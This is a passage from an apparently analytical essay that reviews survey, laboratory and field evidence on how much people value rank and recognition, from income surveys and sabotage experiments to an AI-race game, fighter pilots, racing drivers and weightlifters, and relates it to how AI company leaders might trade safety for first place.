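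Participants seemed to place little or no value on being richer than others if nobody knew. When average income is lower, a person is relatively richer and also looks relatively richer to others. Participants valued this less than an equal improvement in how rich they looked alone, which left no value for actually being richer. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the top of its likely range, being richer than others was worth only 19.3% as much as being thought richer. If AI company leaders are similar, few of them would be content with success that nobody else knew about.

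Participants' preferences varied widely around these averages. About 41% preferred a higher average income, perhaps because a richer society has better public services, and 31% preferred that others think they were poorer. The head of an AI company could belong to any of these groups.

The results also depended on how Bottan and colleagues asked the question. In the main version, people guessed what others would choose. A separate group chose for themselves and preferred, on average, to be thought poorer. Bottan and colleagues think this group was reluctant to seem vain. If so, that is another reason to distrust leaders who deny that status matters to them. But the people who guessed may have thought others vainer than themselves, in which case the main version exaggerates the wish to look rich.

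Recognition mattered much more for school grades than for income. Participants would give up 0.95 points of their actual grade average to have others think it was one point higher. Yet they preferred their peers' real grades to be higher rather than lower, possibly because everyone benefits from a better-educated society. An AI company leader might similarly want the most admired model and still be glad that rivals' models are good, at least if those models seem safe.

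### Happiness and other people's incomes

Nobody in these surveys gained or lost income. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, instead studied how happy Americans were in places where other people really did earn more. The study compared the happiness of people who were married or living with a partner with average earnings in their local area, which typically had well over 100,000 inhabitants. It used 8,944 observations from interviews in 1987–88 and 1992–94.

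Luttmer found that among people with similar incomes, those with richer neighbors were less happy. Where local earnings were twice as high, happiness scores were about 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale, or 13% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). The estimate was about the same size but less certain when he followed the same people over time.

Comparison is a likely reason, because the effect was stronger among people who often socialized with their neighbors. Housing costs are a less likely reason, since renters and homeowners reacted alike. The effect was also about as large for people who earned more than the local average as for those who earned less, so earning more than most people nearby apparently didn't stop them from minding when others earned more.

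But *Where the streets have no name*, a later American study, found that local incomes had no effect on happiness after taking people's own income into account. Participants were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends and coworkers than with those of people on their street. Neighbors may therefore be a poor reference group, and the heads of rival AI companies are more like coworkers.

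Luttmer's study concerns average earnings, while Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness*, tested rank directly. They used 86,679 observations of about 12,000 British adults between 1997 and 2004, and scored each person's income rank from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). After allowing for differences such as age and marital status, the person at the top was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied with life than the person at the bottom. When they put rank and income into the same analysis, rank still predicted satisfaction but income no longer did.

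However, rank explained life satisfaction only slightly better than income did. Together with the other personal characteristics, rank explained 8.38% of the variation, and income explained 8.26%. Rank and income usually rise together, so small changes in method can affect which of them seems to matter. In British data covering a longer period, from 1996 to 2017, both usually seem to matter.

Boyce and colleagues also found that people compare themselves more with those above them than those below. In their best formula, each person above has 1.75 times the weight of each person below. A person's rank score is the number of people below divided by the sum of that number and 1.75 times the number above. In a group of five, moving from last to fourth raises the score by 0.16, while moving from second to first raises it by 0.37.

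If the heads of five AI companies felt this way, the step from second place to first would be worth the most to them. But Boyce and colleagues fitted the formula to a whole population, in which hardly anyone is close to first place, so their result doesn't show that being first brings a bonus of its own, like the one in the earlier example of the two founders.

### Why money can matter as well

Luttmer's results suggest that doubling everyone's income would make people slightly happier, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the analysis designed to measure the effect of people's own income most accurately, doubling it was associated with a gain of 0.25 points in happiness, and doubling the neighbors' earnings with a loss of 0.19, which leaves a gain of 0.06. Under the strictest version of Duesenberry's theory, nobody would be happier, not even people who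 couldn't afford enough to eat, which is hard to believe.

Both effects can hold at once because a raise lets people buy more and also moves them up relative to others. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) reports that most people care about both absolute and relative amounts. Relative amounts mattered even for vacations and insurance, which people mostly value for their own sake. Cars and houses are common status symbols, but absolute amounts mattered for them too.

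Being able to buy more is presumably worth very little to someone with $20 billion, but these studies can't show how little. The logarithm and the steeper formula described earlier can both fit the pattern at ordinary incomes, yet they give vastly different results for billionaires. Surveys therefore can't establish that money has stopped mattering to AI company leaders and that only rank still does.

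### Whether the wish for status can be satisfied

In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research on status in the sense of respect and deference. They concluded that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. They also found that status matters to people of different cultures, ages and personalities, and that the wish for it is more than a need to belong. If that wish doesn't fade once people have enough status, even the most famous AI company leaders might still want more.

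But a universal wish isn't necessarily an endless one. Everybody gets hungry, and a meal still takes the hunger away.

Status differs from food in that people want more of it than others have. In an experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equally high status. In a national survey of 715 people, participants preferred to have higher status than others even if it meant that everyone, including themselves, got less respect. Not everyone who wants this can be satisfied, as Veblen argued, but the person who ranks highest might be.

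These surveys show little sign that people care less about relative position as they get richer, at least within the range of incomes covered. Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of income on people's choices. In the German survey, people in the highest income group were 8 percentage points less likely to choose the relative advantage than people in the lowest, but the difference could be due to chance. People who were more satisfied with their income were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the relative advantage, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses. That would fit the idea that rank matters more once people have enough money.

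A leader who is fully satisfied with first place might still keep racing. In Boyce and colleagues' formula, the person at the top already has the highest possible score, which drops if a rival overtakes them. As long as rivals are close, a leader who is content to be first has to work as hard as one who always wants more. The two would behave differently only if the rivals gave up or the leader began to compare themselves with someone new. A founder who had beaten every other AI company might start to compare themselves with great scientists or heads of state.

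### From ordinary incomes to billions

The highest income group in the German survey started at a household income of €5,000 a month, and no income in Bottan and colleagues' experiments was above $60,000 a year. Larger surveys wouldn't help much, because in a country with 250 million adults and 1,000 billionaires, only about one in fifty random samples of 5,000 people would include a billionaire. The founders of AI companies may also care more about rank than most rich people do, as their choice of such a competitive field suggests.

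Another problem is that the happiness studies show only correlations. Cheerful people may find it easier to earn more, so happiness could be causing higher rank. Following the same people over time removes the effect of differences in temperament that never change. When Boyce and colleagues did this, rank still mattered more than income, but the gap in satisfaction between the bottom and the top shrank to 0.06 standard deviations, about a fifth of its earlier size.

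The survey choices avoid this problem because the researchers decided which options to offer. But giving up a hypothetical €1,000 a month is easy, and people might choose differently if they had to give up real money, as participants in some laboratory experiments do. Most of the surveys also asked about the average person in society, and an AI company leader is already far ahead of that person. A closer test would offer first place among a few rivals whom the person knows by name, at a price that even a billionaire would notice.

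## Laboratory experiments on rank, including an AI race

Experimenters can charge ordinary people real money to come first, though they can't set a price high enough to matter to a billionaire. People who pay more for first place than it can earn them have either made a mistake or want it for some other reason.

### What people pay to come first

In *Status as a Valued Resource*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler divided 80 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania into groups of four and gave each student 30 cards. Each student handed in as many cards as they liked, and the experimenter drew one card from the group's pile. The owner of that card entered a lottery for $20, with a 1 in 30 chance of winning for each card they had kept. A student who had handed in 12 cards, for example, had an 18 in 30 chance.

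In some groups, the experimenter announced who had won the first draw and encouraged the others to congratulate the winner. Students in those groups handed in 17.72 cards on average, compared with 16.09 in the other groups. The difference is only just statistically significant.

Students who wanted only to maximize their expected earnings would have handed in fewer cards in either version. In equilibrium, four such students would each hand in about 13 cards and expect to earn $2.86. Expected earnings fall to $2.32 at the 16.09 cards each handed in without applause, and to $2.05 at the 17.72 cards each handed in with it. The prospect of applause therefore cost each student about 27 cents, or 12% of expected earnings without it. Students may have lost the 54 cents even without applause because they miscalculated or because they enjoyed winning the draw for its own sake.

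Men accounted for the whole increase, from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while women handed in just over 15 either way. This pattern may not be general, because two of the later experiments described below found no such difference between men and women.

Winning the first draw gave the students a chance of $20, but in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013), rank did not affect pay. The researchers paid 585 students in France a fixed €1 a round for ten rounds of turning numbers into letters, a task chosen because it was boring. Students could stop at any time and read a magazine without losing pay. Those who learned nothing about other people's scores solved an average of 23.15 items a round. The average was 28.84 when the screen showed students their rank in a group of three, and the share of cases in which a student did nothing fell from 7.8% to 0.6%.

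In other versions of the experiment, the students could change the ranking after each round by spending five cents of their wage to add one item to their own score or, in a separate version, to take one away from somebody else's. About 35% paid at least once to inflate their own score, and about 35% paid at least once to sabotage another student. But in a typical round, only 15% inflated their score and 7% sabotaged someone. When the screen also showed a gold medal for the best student and a donkey hat for the worst, the share who sabotaged at least once rose to 51%.

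Students who sabotaged someone spent an average of 20 cents in that round, a fifth of their wage. Twenty cents is the same share of €10,000 as $4 million is of $200 billion. The experiment therefore shows that many people will pay a trivial sum for rank, but it doesn't show whether they would pay an amount large enough to matter to them.

The saboteurs mostly targeted the person ranked just above them or tied with them, which suggests they wanted to move up and weren't just being spiteful. Some of the sabotage also looked like revenge, because students who had lost points to a saboteur in the previous round were more likely to sabotage somebody in the next, even though the groups had changed and they didn't know who had sabotaged them.

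Students were less likely to sabotage people from their own school, but they inflated their own scores more when everyone in the group came from the same school. Charness and colleagues suggest that people compete especially hard with their peers as long as nobody gets hurt. Many people at rival AI companies used to be colleagues, so they too might be keener to make their own models look good than to damage one another's.

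Allowing sabotage also removed most of the benefit of the ranking. Students solved only 25.51 items a round when others could sabotage them, and the sabotage itself lowered the average score to 25.09. Some students apparently thought it wasn't worth working for a rank that a rival could pay a few cents to take away.

### Whether anyone else has to know

In Bottan and colleagues' survey experiments, participants seemed to place little or no value on being richer than others if nobody knew. Other people always knew how the students in France ranked, because their group could see the ranking and later groups could see how often they had come first or last. The students at Pennsylvania who paid the most did so to be congratulated in public.

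In *Rank as an inherent incentive*, Tran and Zeckhauser (2012) tested whether rank matters when nobody else sees it. They ran a field experiment in an English course at a university in Hanoi, offering 124 students a practice test every two weeks for a semester and telling them all their scores by phone. Students in one randomly chosen group learned only their scores. Those in a second group also learned their ranks by phone, but received nothing in writing that they could use as proof. For a third group, they also posted the ranks on the university's noticeboard and website.

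At the end of the course, all students took an official English test that many employers use. The group without ranks averaged 604, the group with private ranks 656, and the group with public ranks 680. Scores of 604 and 656 correspond to the 49.5th and 59.5th percentiles of test takers worldwide, which is a large difference for a phone call every two weeks. Students with private ranks also reported studying about 1.3 hours more per week than students without ranks.

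A wish for a better job doesn't easily explain this result. English was equally useful to all three groups, and they all knew their scores. The students were competing in a job market so large that their rank among 124 classmates hardly mattered. Some might have told friends their rank, but they couldn't prove it, and Tran and Zeckhauser gathered from casual conversations that most kept it to themselves. Public ranks may have had an additional effect, but the 24-point difference could be due to chance.

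This doesn't necessarily contradict Bottan and colleagues, who asked about income. A student who ranks high on a test learns something flattering about their ability, whereas someone who is richer than average may just have been lucky. Building the best AI model is more like doing well on a test, so an AI company leader might enjoy a secret success more than the survey results suggest.

Learning their rank can also discourage people, as it did in two experiments by the economist Barankay that Tran and Zeckhauser describe. Online workers were less likely to come back for more work after learning their rank, and furniture salespeople on commission became less productive when they knew how their pay compared with their colleagues'. People may give up when they find out they rank lower than they thought. The heads of the leading AI companies are less likely to react this way, since anyone discouraged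 by a low rank has probably left the race already.

### Rank and risk

For AI, whether people take greater risks when they care about rank matters more than whether they work harder or spend 20 cents, since those do little harm.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, had 252 finance professionals divide money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight rounds. In one version, participants saw only their own results and were paid based on how much money they ended up with. In another, pay worked the same way, but they also saw an anonymous ranking of participants. In a third, the ranking affected their pay.

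Professionals who were behind took significantly more risk when they could see the ranking, even though it didn't affect their pay. Making pay depend on rank barely changed this pattern. The founder in the earlier example behaved the same way, accepting a bad bet because it offered a chance of overtaking a richer rival.

Kirchler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 432 students, for lower stakes. Students who were behind took more risk when rank affected their pay, but not when it had no effect on pay. Finance may attract people who care about rank, or years of bonuses and league tables may teach them to care. Either could also be true of people who run AI companies. In further experiments, which brought the total to 657 professionals, the result was the same for men and women, and whether the task was described as an investment or in abstract terms.

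*Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* also reports important differences in how students and factory employees respond to public rankings and rank-based pay. Experiments with students may therefore be a poor guide to AI company leaders, and may understate how much rank matters, at least when it comes to risk.

*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether publicly announcing the winners or losers changed how much risk 330 professionals and 864 students took. The announcements made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk without them.

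### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

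The player who was ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied got £1 each. In each round, players also earned 2p each if both chose Safe and 4p each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 4.8p and the other got 1.2p.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback at the end that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Their chance of a setback was their share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

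Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and earn £1.18 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and has only a 6.7% chance of a setback, so their average earnings rise to £2.06, while the other player gets £0.17. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie and earn an average of £0.54 each. Each player is therefore tempted to choose Unsafe to get ahead, but if both keep doing so, they earn less than if they had both always chosen Safe.

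Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. About 44% of the participants were from South Africa, and the average age was 28.

### What went with Unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

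They added the 10% version after seeing these results, and participants in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The increase is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis, which controls for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance, because anyone who tries enough analyses will find one.

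In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The link was weaker in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout the race. In that analysis, the rival's last move just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the participant's own last move was a stronger predictor.

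The evidence about race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. The table shows how being one step ahead of the rival changes the chance of choosing Unsafe for someone whose chance is 50% when level. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if position had no effect.

| Analysis | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
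| Assumes that position matters equally whatever happened in the last round | 53% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Same, taking the participant's first choice into account | 52% | Above 0.1 |
| Lets the effect of position depend on the last round | 44% | 0.113 |
| Same, taking the participant's first choice into account | 43% | 0.048 |
| Type of analysis planned in advance | 43% | 0.064 |

Only the fourth result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and only barely. The last three rows apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If only the participant had chosen Unsafe, the chance in the fourth analysis is 54%, so being ahead would go with slightly more risk rather than less.

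One reason the sign changes is that positions were not assigned at random. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so the leaders tended to be people who liked choosing Unsafe. That could hide a real tendency to take more risk when behind. The results are compatible with such a tendency but far from establishing it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the race with language models as players, also describes the human findings about position and the rival's moves as exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote that paper.

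### Why falling behind also cost money

Even if falling behind did make people choose Unsafe, their motive could have been money rather than rank. In the nine-round example, the player who finished half a step behind earned £1.01 less than they would have from a tie, so anyone who wanted the money had good reason to catch up.

Because losers could not suffer a setback, a player who was sure to lose had another reason to choose Unsafe, which would bring the higher payment in every round at no risk. A player who was comfortably ahead had a reason to choose Safe, since another Unsafe choice would have put the £2 at greater risk. So even players who cared nothing about rank would have tended to choose Unsafe when behind and Safe when ahead.

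Money can also explain why people copied their rivals. If one player chose Unsafe, the other had to do the same at some point to keep a chance of winning some of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute these choices to "fear of falling behind", which could mean a fear of losing rank, money or both. They acknowledge that they varied only the size of the risk, not the competition, so no version shows how people behave when first place is worth nothing.

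Kirchler and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that rank alone can make people take risks, because it included a ranking with no money attached. However, the professionals in it were choosing investments and had no rival company to beat.

### How to separate rank from money

A better test would pay people for their own progress and nothing for being ahead. For example, each step could earn 10p over nine rounds, and everyone, wherever they finish, could face a risk of losing everything at the end. As before, that risk would be 60% multiplied by their share of Unsafe choices. Someone who always chooses Safe would earn 90p. One Unsafe choice would raise this to 95p but add a 6.7% chance of losing it all, so average earnings would fall to just under 89p. With three Unsafe choices they would fall to 84p, and with nine to 54p. People who want the highest average earnings should therefore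 always choose Safe, whatever the rival does and whoever is ahead.

The experimenters would randomly choose half of the pairs to see who was ahead after each round and who won at the end. Players in the other pairs would see only their own progress. Some people would choose Unsafe because they enjoy gambling or don't understand the rules, but random assignment should make them equally common in both groups. If people chose Unsafe more often when they could see the ranking, the money they lost by doing so would measure what they were willing to pay for rank. The first Unsafe choice costs only a little over a penny, so the experiment could detect even a faint wish to be ahead.

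People might also copy a rival's moves without caring who wins. To check for this, the experimenters could show a third group the same kind of moves but explain that they came from an earlier participant who was not a competitor. They could also toss a coin in each pair to decide who starts one step ahead, so that being behind would result from luck rather than the players' earlier choices.

Adding a £2 prize for some pairs would show how much of the effect comes from money. To distinguish rank from recognition, the experimenters could reveal the winner either to the two players alone or to everyone taking part. To distinguish rank from power, they could let the winner secretly decide how to divide a sum of money among other participants, which would give the winner power without recognition.

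Setbacks in this design would still hurt only the people who chose Unsafe, as they did in Fernández Domingos and Han's race. An accident with powerful AI could also harm rivals and people outside the race. To test how people respond to that risk, the experimenters could make one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Some participants might then take more care to avoid hurting the other player, while others might take less because a careless rival could ruin them however careful they were.

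## Rivalry and risk among pilots, racing drivers and athletes

In laboratory experiments, people give up a few dollars at most to come first. In war and dangerous sports, they can die trying, a risk that would matter to a billionaire too. Studies of pilots and racing drivers therefore test the desire for rank at far higher stakes, although the researchers could only observe rivalries, not create them.

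### Fighter pilots and their former comrades

*Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,081 German fighter pilots of the Second World War who had each shot down at least one enemy plane. The average pilot shot down 0.67 planes a month and had a 5% monthly risk of loss, meaning that he disappeared from the records before the war ended. Ager and colleagues confirmed that two-thirds of the lost pilots had died. Some of the others were captured, went missing or were severely wounded.

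One of the highest honours a pilot could receive was a mention in the armed forces' daily bulletin, which was broadcast on the radio and printed in the press. The bulletin mostly described the fighting, but it occasionally named a soldier for an achievement such as a 150th victory. Fewer than 1,200 of the 18 million men who served were mentioned, among them 60 fighter pilots. The number of mentions was not fixed, so one pilot's mention did not reduce another's chance of receiving one.

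A squadron had 8 to 12 pilots, and the air force often moved them around, so most pilots came to have former comrades in other units. Ager and colleagues looked at what these former comrades did when the bulletin named one of them. Pilots in the same squadron face the same weather and enemies, so they often do well in the same months. Former comrades posted elsewhere share fewer of these conditions. A pilot's mention might also hurt other pilots' chances of promotion, but it would hurt former comrades no more than strangers. If former comrades react more strongly than strangers, the reason is probably personal.

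In June 1944, for example, the bulletin named Franz Doerr, who had shot down 12 planes in a day. Walter Schuck, who had left Doerr's squadron 20 months earlier, scored 30 victories that month, after 8, 11 and 10 in the previous three. This case proves little by itself, because Schuck had moved to another squadron of the same wing and may have met more enemies that month. But the effects did not change significantly when Ager and colleagues counted only former comrades whose bases were far apart, even by 1,000 miles.

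In months when the bulletin named a pilot, his former comrades' risk of loss was 75% higher than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for each man's record, aircraft, squadron, front and the date. They also scored 0.38 more victories each, on average. For pilots in general, the risk of loss rose by less than a quarter in months when the bulletin named anyone.

Good pilots may have served with other good pilots, so Ager and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. For 72 of the mentions, they found pilots with similar records whom the bulletin could have named but didn't, and followed those pilots' former comrades as well. After a mention, the honoured pilots' former comrades had 2.1 times this group's risk of loss and scored 0.46 more victories a month. When the comparison covered only the six months before and after, the risk was 2.9 times as high and the gain was 0.31 victories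 a month.

The pilots the bulletin did not mention averaged more victories that month than those it did, 10.4 against 8.0, yet their former comrades did not react. So pilots seem to have responded to recognition and not just to a rival's score. But a pilot on another front might not have known the score until the bulletin reported it.

### Aces and average pilots

After a former comrade was mentioned, the top 20% of pilots scored about one more victory per month. Their risk of being lost was 1.8 times as high, but this increase could be due to chance. The other 80% gained only 0.23 victories per month, and their risk was 2.6 times as high. Ager and colleagues conclude that average pilots gained little and died much more often.

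Top and average pilots may have been more alike than this suggests. One extra victory was 42% of a top pilot's monthly average, and an extra 0.23 was 47% of an average pilot's, so both groups improved by about the same proportion. The estimate of the top pilots' risk is also so imprecise that their risk could have risen as much as everyone else's.

The pilots were in more danger partly because they fought more often. In the logbooks of 14 pilots, combat missions rose from 50–60% of flights before a former comrade's mention to more than 75% just after it. Ager and colleagues think pilots also took more chances in each fight, because losses rose relative to the number of days on which pilots scored a victory. This evidence is weaker, since flying more missions without shooting anything down would also raise that ratio.

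The pilots don't seem to have reacted mainly to impress people they knew. They gained 0.87 victories a month when none of their other comrades had flown with the honoured pilot, but 0.40 when half of them had. If they had mainly wanted to impress acquaintances, the gain should have been largest when many of those acquaintances also knew him. Pilots from the honoured man's home region didn't react unless they had served with him. The students in Hanoi who worked harder for a rank that nobody else could see may have had a similar motive.

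Pilots may have flown the extra missions for reasons other than rivalry, though. A former comrade's honour could have inspired them, or convinced them that they could win one too.

### Collisions between drivers of similar standing

Pilots who tried to outdo a former comrade endangered themselves but not him, whereas racing drivers can injure each other. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, studied 506 two-car collisions from 1970 to 2014 that put at least one driver out of a race. They scored each pair of drivers on how similar their results had been that season. Two drivers who had beaten and lost to the same people scored close to 1, and the least similar pair scored 0.

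The researchers expected similar drivers to collide more often because neither has an obvious reason to give way. In a simple comparison, the odds that two drivers ever collided were more than ten times higher at the top of the similarity scale than at the bottom. Such collisions are rare, happening about once for every 380 times two drivers entered the same race.

Similar drivers also tend to start close together, which gives them more chances to collide. But Piezunka and colleagues still found the link after allowing for starting positions, championship points and each driver's history of collisions. They also found it when they compared the same pair at different times, so lasting traits such as an aggressive temperament can't fully explain it.

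The link was statistically significant among successful drivers, among drivers close in age, and late in the season, but not among other drivers or earlier in the season. It was also significant in safe weather but not in dangerous weather. Perhaps drivers stop fighting over status when they are more afraid of dying, or when injuring a rival would disgrace them. However, presumably fewer races take place in dangerous weather, which would make any link harder to detect.

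Piezunka and colleagues quote the driver Fernando Alonso, who said it had been important to become champion while Michael Schumacher was still racing, because people would then value the title more. For someone who thinks this way, first place is worth less if the strongest rival drops out.

### Defending a place and gaining one

In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) compared two reasons for taking risks in NASCAR, the American stock car series: to move up the rankings and to stop others from moving past. Drivers crashed more when many lower-ranked competitors were close enough to overtake them in the rankings. Having many competitors just above them mattered less. The effect of close competitors below was greatest when the rankings were stable, perhaps because a driver who lost a place then had little hope of regaining it.

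Weightlifters announce each weight before they try it, so the risk they choose is public, whereas a crash doesn't show who took the risk or whether it was deliberate. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses the records of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets three attempts in each of two styles, and the best successful lift in each style counts. A heavier weight can add more to the score, but each extra kilogram raises the chance of failure by about 1.2 percentage points.

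The same athlete announced at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when leading, or 0.9 kg more in a simpler analysis. The difference shrank below sixth place and disappeared by about 17th. An extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points.

The gaps between competitors also affected how much weight lifters announced. Lifters who were close behind one rival and far ahead of the next announced 1.2 kg more than lifters with rivals close on both sides. Lifters with a rival close behind and none close ahead announced 1.2 kg less.

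Lifters in the lead also performed worse. At a given weight, lifters were at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the likely reason, because success rates were also lower at the more prestigious competitions.

### Who takes the extra risk

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) found in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that fund managers who are far enough ahead reduce their risk to protect their lead, and that managers who are behind don't add risk to catch up. The table combines this with the results for pilots and athletes.

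| Position | Took more risk | Took less risk, or no more |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Fighter pilots after a former comrade's mention | Weightlifters below about 17th place |
| Just behind the leaders | Weightlifters, most of all in sixth place | Fund managers |
| Nearly level with a rival | Formula One drivers | – |
| Threatened from close behind | NASCAR drivers | Weightlifters with nobody close above them |
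| Far ahead | – | Fund managers |

Pilots and weightlifters differ most when they are far behind. The honoured pilots had an average of 67 victories when they were mentioned, while the average pilot in the data scored about 11 in the whole war. Most of their former comrades had no hope of catching up but still took more risk. A weightlifter in 17th place has little to gain from a slightly better result because only the top three win medals, whereas each extra victory may have improved a pilot's standing a little. AI company leaders might likewise give up or slow down when they fall far behind if they care only about first place, but might not if they care about every step in the ranking.

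When rivals are close behind, NASCAR drivers take more risks and weightlifters take fewer, probably because a weightlifter can defend a place by choosing a safe weight, while a driver who slows down loses it. An AI race is more like driving, since a company that slows down lets its rivals pass. For this reason, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts safety when a second team is close behind.

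Followers may look reckless beside leaders either because followers gamble or because leaders play safe. Earlier studies that Genakos and Pagliero cite found that fund managers with poor results at midyear increased their risk, whereas Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in risk-taking to cautious leaders. If followers are gambling, an AI race could stay dangerous even when one careful company has a large lead. The AI race game's evidence about falling behind is too weak to show which explanation is right.

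Who the opponent is may matter too. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) used a laboratory experiment and data on American football plays, and found that rivalry itself increases risk taking.

### Whether AI company leaders would react the same way

The heads of AI companies compete with a few people they know, including former colleagues. Press reports and public tests of AI models regularly show who is ahead, much as the bulletin did. The danger may also be real. If these leaders respond as the pilots did, they should speed up when a rival succeeds, especially one they once worked with.

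INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You on a Collision Course with a Workplace Rival?* applies the Formula One findings to ordinary workplaces. But Piezunka and colleagues expect conflict only when rivals can't join forces and don't see leaving or trying harder as a better option. AI company leaders can often do one of these three things instead. Chief executives whose rivals win awards are a closer comparison than drivers or pilots.

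Pilots who took risks for rank were mostly risking their own lives, so they must have cared about rank a great deal. Much of the danger from AI falls on people outside the companies, so a leader might take a dangerous shortcut while caring far less about rank. Other leaders might gamble with their own lives but refuse to endanger strangers. The pilots' behavior can't show how common either kind of leader is, because the people the pilots harmed were enemies they had orders to fight.

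Money is another possible motive in the sports. Medal-winning weightlifters get sponsorships and sometimes government jobs, and lifters in fourth place took noticeably more risk than those in third. Those in fourth may have wanted the money or the honour that comes with a medal. *Prize Structure and Performance*, which covers 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009, also supports the theory that gaps between prizes affect how people compete. Money is a less convincing explanation for the Formula One collisions, because the link held after allowing for championship points. It is least convincing for the pilots, since a former comrade's mention did not change the material reward for another victory.

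The pilots were also under orders and could not quit. Allied pilots rotated out of combat after a set tour, but German pilots had no such limit. Once a fight began, their superiors had little control over them, so they chose some of the extra risk themselves. AI company leaders are much freer to quit. Those who stay may therefore care more about rank than the average pilot did, or they may have other reasons.

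Pilots and drivers often have to decide in seconds, while the head of an AI company can spend weeks considering a release and ask for advice. But advice may not help much if the advisers also want to win. In weightlifting, coaches typically choose the weights announced, yet lifters still take more risk when they are just behind the leaders.

Rivals may be willing to stop if they can stop together. During the Battle of Britain, the German pilots Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had nearly the same number of victories. According to Ager and colleagues, when the head of the air force, Hermann Göring, ordered Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings, Mölders went only on the condition that Galland be grounded for three days too. Göring agreed, although this took one of his best pilots out of combat. Rival AI companies have no common superior who could order them all to stop, though a government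 might try.

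## What chief executives and founders give up for prestige and control

The pilots accepted danger to win recognition, whereas chief executives and founders mostly give up money, either their own or their shareholders', so economists can try to estimate how much. Chief executives and founders also resemble the heads of AI companies more closely than pilots or students do, although very few are nearly as rich as those heads.

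### Money as a way of keeping score

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that the desire to consume explained very little about entrepreneurs. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English translation, 1934), he argued that if business leaders worked for the things money buys, they would soon stop because of diminishing marginal utility. In his experience, they stopped only when they no longer had the strength to continue. They also worked too hard to have time to enjoy what very large incomes usually buy.

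Schumpeter described three groups of motives among entrepreneurs. The first is the dream of founding "a private kingdom", usually with a dynasty to inherit it. He thought business success was the closest a modern person could come to medieval lordship, and that it especially fascinated people who had no other route to social distinction. The second is the will to conquer, which makes business a kind of sport. People with this motive want to prove themselves superior to others, and they value money mainly as a sign that they have won. The third is the joy of creating, of getting things done, or simply of using one's energy and ingenuity.

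The wish for a private kingdom is a wish for both power and autonomy, and the will to conquer is a wish for rank. The joy of creating differs from both, and from the belief that one's own company should win. A leader motivated only by the joy of creating wouldn't mind if a rival finished first, but would hate an agreement to stop work, even one that kept all the companies level with each other.

If money is a score, someone with a huge fortune and all the houses they want may still want more, because a score can always be higher and a rival can always overtake it. Schumpeter thought money made a good score because it measures relative success accurately and doesn't depend much on other people's opinions. He also thought that only the desire for a private kingdom really required private property, and that society could in principle satisfy the other two motives without letting anyone get rich.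 AI companies already have other scores, such as their models' results on public tests, so a leader might be indifferent to another billion dollars and still fight hard for first place on one of those tests.

Schumpeter gave no data on motives, and he said none of his conclusions about the economy depended on them. Later economists have tried to find out what executives give up.

### Lower pay at admired companies

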